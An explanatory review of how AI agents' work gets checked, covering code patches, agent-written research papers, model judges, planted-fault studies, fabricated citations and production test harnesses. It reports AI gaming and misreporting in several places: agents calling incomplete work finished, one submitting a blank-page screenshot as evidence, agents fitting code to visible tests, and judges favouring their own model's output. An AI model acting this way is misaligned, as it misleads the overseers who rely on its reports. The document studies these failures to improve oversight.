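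The drop from 38% to zero isn't comparable with the 24.2 points. In 2025, METR's own staff reviewed the patches without blinding or a baseline of human patches. They rejected patches for missing tests, which the maintainers in the later study were told to ignore. The tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. And accepting none of four passing patches is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53%, so the two results don't contradict each other.

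### Research papers that their intended readers rejected

Tests and linters cover less of the job when the output is a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

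The agents completed all of the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduces every result in their papers. A verification layer that reran this code and compared the numbers would have passed both papers. But the original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no working internal signal exists. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Each experiment may have been correct, but they didn't support the conclusion. The agents also had to submit a paper, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have encouraged a negative result.

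A program could have caught some of the faults. The conference allows nine pages, and both papers ran onto a tenth. The agents had instructions about the limit but did not follow them.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. A model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognized a good one.

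This comparison was not blind, because the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they published the reviews so that others can check them. They also reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, and the resulting draft had many of the same weaknesses. The comparison covers only two papers, both on hard questions.

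### How closely model judges agree with experts

A model judge is the obvious substitute when experts are expensive and tests cover only part of the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this substitute works for office work in 44 occupations, from legal documents to engineering drawings. Experts from each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by other experts, and said which they preferred. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

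A verdict $H$ is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert and the automated grader, with verdict $A$, is the average of

$$1 - |H - A|.$$

If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, their agreement is 0.5. On this measure, the grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

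Two graders who each flip a coin to choose between the two pieces of work would agree 50% of the time, so the five-point difference is more substantial than it looks. The grader's agreement is 15.7 points above that chance level and the experts' is 20.8 points above it, which puts the grader's margin at about three quarters of the experts'.

A judge could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so the experts' 70.8% isn't a ceiling either. This judge didn't exceed it, but a better one might. Suppose that on every task, 80% of experts would prefer the same piece of work. Two randomly chosen experts would then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a random expert 80% of the time.

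The grader's agreement with the experts also varied with the model that produced the work, which an average doesn't show. The grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from an expert's, so an agreement rate measured on last year's models may be too high for this year's. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them, for example because they required internet access. They don't consider the grader a full replacement for experts.

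In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several of them credited the AI reviewers with reading the authors' code. One wrote, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out," about a fault that, if real, would have invalidated the paper's core data. Another expert checked two of the AI reviewers' claims by asking Claude Code, so the human assessment relied partly on AI.

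### How many planted faults reviewers catch

All of these comparisons use human judgment as the standard, although the maintainers' 68% shows that reviewers don't always reproduce each other's decisions. Conference reviewers are no more consistent. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Peer reviewers have also missed invented citations.

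Researchers can't tell from a disagreement who is wrong, so they plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of the largest, which were off by four.

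If one rating in ten is wrong, only about a third of such objections are justified, according to the earlier formula for precision. The experts also rarely acted on their doubts. After seeing the AI's rating, they revised their own in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of those without one.

An agent's actions on websites are harder to check than ratings, because the reviewer has to follow a long series of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise such an agent. The employees could read its log, look at screenshots and correct it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a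 shopping cart, but the cart contained two. A program that read the cart, as in the refund example, would have caught this error.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with this display, but the accuracy of their final verdicts hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the old display. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Listing assumptions may therefore help careful reviewers but also make careless reviewers more confident in wrong verdicts.

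Model reviewers also miss planted defects, and their results depend heavily on the model. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), 47 of 65 defects planted in scientific code got past an automatic gate and reached a model reviewer. The models tested caught between 31 and 46 of the 47. They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes that had no planted defect, and the three models that caught the most defects raised the most objections to those changes. Most of the objections were about real weaknesses, so counting them as false rejections is somewhat harsh.

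A model reviewer has particular trouble with rules that don't appear in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment with five functions that each broke a convention of some profession. One interpolated interest rates linearly, when the convention was to interpolate their logarithms. In all five runs, the model criticized something else and declared the method correct. For other functions it found the fault every time. A human reviewer from finance would be more likely to catch the interest rate error. So would a simple test, provided somebody had written the convention into the specification.

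### Whether a passed test makes reviewers less careful

A direct experiment would show the same faulty patch to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and give only one group a report that the patch had passed its tests. None of the studies here did this. METR told all of its maintainers that the patches had passed, so its results can't show how they would have reviewed without that information.

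*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a blind comparison with human reviewers. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered correct code and sometimes faulty code. Some of the faulty code failed the automatic checks run before merging, and some passed. Participants readily found the faults when a check failed, but when the checks passed, they often missed the faults and remained confident. Some checked the code only in general ways that couldn't have exposed the fault, and others misread evidence of it.

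This shows that a failed check directs people's attention to a fault, but not that a passed check makes them less attentive than having no check would. The faults that passed may also have been harder to find. The researchers heard similar accounts of everyday use in interviews with 12 other people. One participant rarely looked at an agent's work unless it failed. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

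Observations of working developers agree with this, though they are weaker evidence. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) compared reviews on GitHub, where projects now run automated checks, with an earlier study of reviews on the Gerrit platform. Reviewers on GitHub commented more on superficial improvements to test code and less on defects. The checks may not be the cause, because the platforms also differ in other ways, such as whether a review is mandatory. In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

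Some people are willing to trust AI output without checking it. After a short trial of a system that summarizes research literature, 22 of the 63 participants in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings measure attitude rather than behavior, and participants might be more careful with their own work.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling passwords. Warnings did not overcome the participants' reliance on its advice. A one-line deterministic check could search the code for MD5.

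## What is seen where such checks are in use

In an experiment, researchers give a check to one group and withhold it from a comparable control group. Companies, conferences and journals usually introduce a check for everyone at once, so they have no control group. If the work then improves, nobody can tell whether the cause was the check or something else, such as a better model or more careful staff. Records from everyday use can still show how common a check is, what gets past it and how particular failures happened.

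### How teams check the agents they run

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed their answers about 86 agents in regular use or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams. The survey question about evaluation methods drew 31 answers, and each respondent could name several methods.

| Method | Share of the 31 answers |
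|---|---|
| Human review | 74% |
| Model judge | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% |

Of the respondents, 74% use at least some human review. According to the paper's abstract, they "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they rely on most. Because there were so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 88%.

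Sixty respondents answered a question about how long their agents work alone. In 68% of cases, the agent takes fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed fix the order of their agent's tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then looks for risks. Another investigates failures in running software and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change anything. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it restricts the agent to a sandbox with strict automated tests. Limits like these reduce the harm a faulty output can do before someone looks at it.

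Rule-based checks may be less common because many tasks have no quick test. Teams with coding agents can compile the code and run its tests, but the insurance team may learn of a mistake only when an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's approval is late. The 74% figure for human review therefore doesn't show that teams prefer it when they have a good automatic test.

All the interviewed teams that use a model judge combine it with human reviewers. The judge scores its confidence in each output, and outputs with low scores go to an expert. Experts also review a random sample of the high-scoring outputs so the team can estimate how many accepted outputs are wrong.

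The survey can't show that any of these practices made an agent succeed, because it covers agents that reached a pilot or regular use, and abandoned projects may have used the same methods. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. They finished collecting data in November 2025 and advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

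### References in 56,381 conference papers

Scientific publishing offers a much larger record, because researchers can check the references in papers that reviewers have already approved. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked about 2.2 million references in papers published at eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025.

Their program looks for each reference's title in two bibliographic sources and then on the web. If it finds no match, a language model rereads the reference in case the program misread it, and the program searches again. It flags a reference only if no title it finds is more than 90% similar to the cited one. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references, each at least twice.

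| What the flagged reference was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A valid reference | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| A website or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
| A work that nobody could trace | 603 | 23.8% |
| A real work with wrong details | 136 | 5.4% |

Only 29% of the flags from Xu and colleagues' program were right, but this is a high share for such a rare fault. The 739 faulty references are about one in 3,000, and at that rate fewer than 1% of the flags from Kim and colleagues' cascade would be right, even with its best results. Xu and colleagues' program wrongly flags fewer than one reference in a thousand because a match in any one source clears the reference. But it compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors.

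Xu and colleagues looked for missed faults by checking 400 of the references that the program had accepted, and found none. By the rule of three, the error rate among accepted references could still be as high as about 0.75%. In 2.2 million references, that would be some 16,000 faults, more than 20 times as many as they found. They describe their count of faults as a likely lower bound.

Faulty references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents writing whole sections with little supervision caused the rise, but they acknowledge that the timing alone isn't enough to establish this. Longer reference lists could also raise the share, since a single faulty reference is enough for a paper to count as affected.

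People produced faulty citations before they had chatbots. A 2022 paper cites a work called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the proceedings of the conference named in the citation. Sixteen papers cite an article known as AugMix under the same wrong title. Xu and colleagues found this title in the citation that OpenReview, a website for conference papers and reviews, provides for copying. Authors may have copied the mistake from there without using a language model.

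### The biomedical audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

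This is a tenfold rise in the share of papers that contain invented references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the rate of invented references themselves rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. In total, the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

For each reference in the audit that had an identifier from the medical database PubMed, a program fetched the PubMed record and compared it with the details in the reference. If they didn't match, filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles. The program then searched four databases for the title. It classified a title that appeared in none of them as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong identifier as an ordinary error.

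The researchers put their system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 flagged references may be real. Wrong flags can't explain the rise. If they were equally common in every year, there would be about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. Subtracting them lowers the 2023 figure from 4 to 2.5 and the early 2026 figure from 56.9 to 55.4, which makes the proportional increase larger.

The number of invented references that the audit missed is less certain. Practical Neurology lists among the audit's limitations that it estimated precision but not recall (the detection rate). The audit also left out every reference without a PubMed identifier, almost a quarter of the 126 million. Invented references may well lack an identifier, so the audit could have missed many.

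Like Xu and colleagues, the researchers couldn't determine the cause. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with early chatbots would have reached the database. But the researchers also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. Two people co-wrote 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Changes in which journals the database covers may also have contributed.

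The conference papers showed no comparable rise in 2024, although computer scientists had access to the same chatbots. The two records may still be consistent, because even in 2025 invented references appeared in only about 0.2% of biomedical papers, and the conference figures had already varied by that much from year to year. Xu and colleagues also count real works with badly wrong titles, so their baseline is higher and a small rise in invented references would be hard to see.

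According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. In one paper, 18 of 30 references were invented.

### What reviewers let through

All of these papers came from venues that use human reviewers. One of the most prominent cases is NeurIPS 2025, where each paper had three to five reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the accepted papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* that they confirmed at least 100 invented references in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned.

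The 53 papers alone aren't enough to calculate the reviewers' detection rate, which also depends on how many submissions they turned down because of invented references. The same 53 papers would have appeared whether reviewers did well and caught 500 such submissions or did badly and caught five.

In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, many said they don't check references carefully, either as reviewers or as authors. Thirty of them answered questions about their work as reviewers. Of these, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a reference of being fake. Of all 94 respondents, 39 copy reference entries into their own papers without checking them. Among the 75 who use AI tools, 13 cite papers that a tool has suggested without reading them.

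The respondents chose to take part, and people tend to overstate their diligence, so checking may be even rarer than the survey suggests. The NeurIPS papers therefore show that approval by several experts isn't evidence that anyone looked up the references, but we can learn little from them about how well reviewers would verify references if asked.

GPTZero's collection has since become a test set for other checkers. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Hallucination Detector* that their tool declined to verify 94 of the 100 references. The set contains no real references, so a tool that rejected everything would have scored 100. It also contains only fabricated references that GPTZero's program had flagged, and these may be easier for other programs to catch than the ones it missed.

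### Screening by the conferences themselves

The next large machine-learning conference, ICLR 2026, screened submissions before accepting them, as its chairs describe in a retrospective. A program extracted each paper's references and looked them up in several databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example by flagging references to real papers whose foreign-language titles had been translated into English.

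The chairs therefore treated a flag as a reason to investigate. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, examined the flagged references first. The program chairs then checked all of them by hand, and at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. Papers confirmed to contain invented references were rejected, but their authors could appeal.

In this arrangement, a missing database record isn't enough to reject a paper. People review only what the program flags, which is much less work than reading every reference in 19,525 submissions. They can therefore correct the program's false rejections but not its false acceptances.

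ICLR rejected 779 submissions in total for procedural and content violations, but it doesn't say how many of those were for invented references. It calls the false-positive rate "significant" without giving a number. Without these figures, other conferences that copy the procedure can't predict how many flags their staff would have to check.

ACL, a conference on language technology, screened its 2026 papers much later, after it had accepted them and no longer had to keep the authors anonymous. A program flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee examined them. They confirmed references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers and rejected those papers, although some authors had probably made travel plans. The papers now have to go through the normal resubmission process.

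The ACL chairs also mention that reviewers had found many nonexistent references earlier, and that the conference had rejected those submissions. But the reviewers missed more than 100 other papers with such references, which a program found in a single late check.

Conferences disagree about what to do when a paper cites a work that doesn't exist. In a January 2026 blog post, Jessica asks whether one invented reference should be enough to reject a paper, and what it reveals about the rest of the work. That can't be answered from these records, because the checks establish only that a cited work doesn't exist. Finding out whether papers with invented references also have worse experiments would require comparing them with similar papers whose references are sound.

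### Evidence from a running system

Some companies have built their own checks for the code that agents write. In *Make Every PR Prove Itself*, the security company Abnormal AI reports that its agents submit more than 200 changes a day for review. Its engineers could learn little from passing unit tests about whether a change was safe to merge, so they often had to run the code themselves. The company now requires each change from its internal harness to come with evidence from a running system, such as a screenshot, a service's response or a log entry.

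To produce this evidence, an agent starts a "testbox", a temporary environment that closely resembles the company's live system. In it, the agent runs its changed version of a service, with separate copies of the databases that service needs. Requests to any other service go to one shared test system. This is much cheaper than copying the whole platform for every change. In a recent two-week period, half of the testboxes were ready within 112 seconds.

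In one example, an agent had to make a service return two more values for each message: the time a rule engine evaluated it and the delay since it was sent. The agent started the changed service, stored four records with known times, and requested them a few at a time. The returned times matched the stored ones, the delays were right (including a delay of zero), and each record appeared exactly once. A reviewer can compare these results with the task without working through the code.

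An agent can submit genuine evidence that doesn't support its claim. In an early case, an agent submitted a screenshot of a blank page as proof that the page worked. The server had reported success and sent the right page title, but the content never loaded. The screenshot tool now measures how many pixels differ from the most common colour and shows the text that appeared on the page. This catches blank pages, but a page full of wrong numbers would pass the pixel check, so somebody would still have to read the text.

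A second failure was harder to see because it produced no error. Each testbox redirects a service to the testbox's own databases, but two components ignored the redirection and connected to the wrong database, so a test could have passed on the wrong data. Abnormal AI now records which systems each testbox contacts and compares them with the list declared at the start. As with GitLab's sandbox, the environment needed a check separate from the one on the agent's code.

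The company writes a test plan before the agent writes any code, which makes it harder for the agent to pick whatever evidence suits the finished change. However, if the plan is based on a misreading of the request, it will require the wrong evidence, and the agent can supply that evidence honestly. When a fault reaches the live system, engineers add a check for it to the testboxes and the planning instructions. This should make similar faults easier to catch, but it doesn't help catch kinds of fault that nobody has seen yet.

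Abnormal AI counted more than 3,000 testboxes across 64 engineering teams in July 2026. At over 200 changes a day, its agents would submit more than 4,000 changes in 20 working days. These figures don't contradict the company's rule, because one testbox may serve several changes and some changes may need only simpler checks. But they don't show whether every change came with evidence from a running service. The company, which also uses the post to recruit engineers, reports no rate of faults or reversed changes from before or after it introduced testboxes.

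### Tests that run when the agent stops

ZenML's *Deterministic Verification Layer for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a talk by a developer at the company Checkout who built a simpler system. The developer used Claude to write software and kept finding small but important gaps in work that Claude had reported as complete. More detailed instructions didn't remove the need to check.

The developer's program, Vector, uses hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. When Claude finishes, a hook runs the tests the developer has listed in a configuration file. If any fail, Vector sends the results back to Claude, which tries again until they all pass. The developer no longer has to notice each failure and ask for a correction.

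This meets two of Afoud and Wu's conditions, because the verdict comes from outside the agent and the agent can't ignore it. They also require a limit on the number of attempts, which the summary doesn't mention. An agent that sees every failure and can retry indefinitely can fit its code to the listed tests, as the agents in SpecBench did. Running a few held-out tests at the end would show whether the agent had done this.

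The developer argues that a strong set of checks lets a team replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. ZenML notes that the talk gave no measurements to support this, and that repeated attempts by a weak model could cost more than one attempt by a strong one. By the earlier formula, a larger share of the weak model's accepted programs may also be faulty. A team could test the claim by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the cost and hidden faults of the accepted work.

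An engineer from Anthropic suggested to the developer that better models would make such a system unnecessary. This made the developer doubt whether the work was worthwhile, but they later concluded that a more capable model could still report work as complete when it wasn't. The summary contains no data from Checkout that could settle the question.
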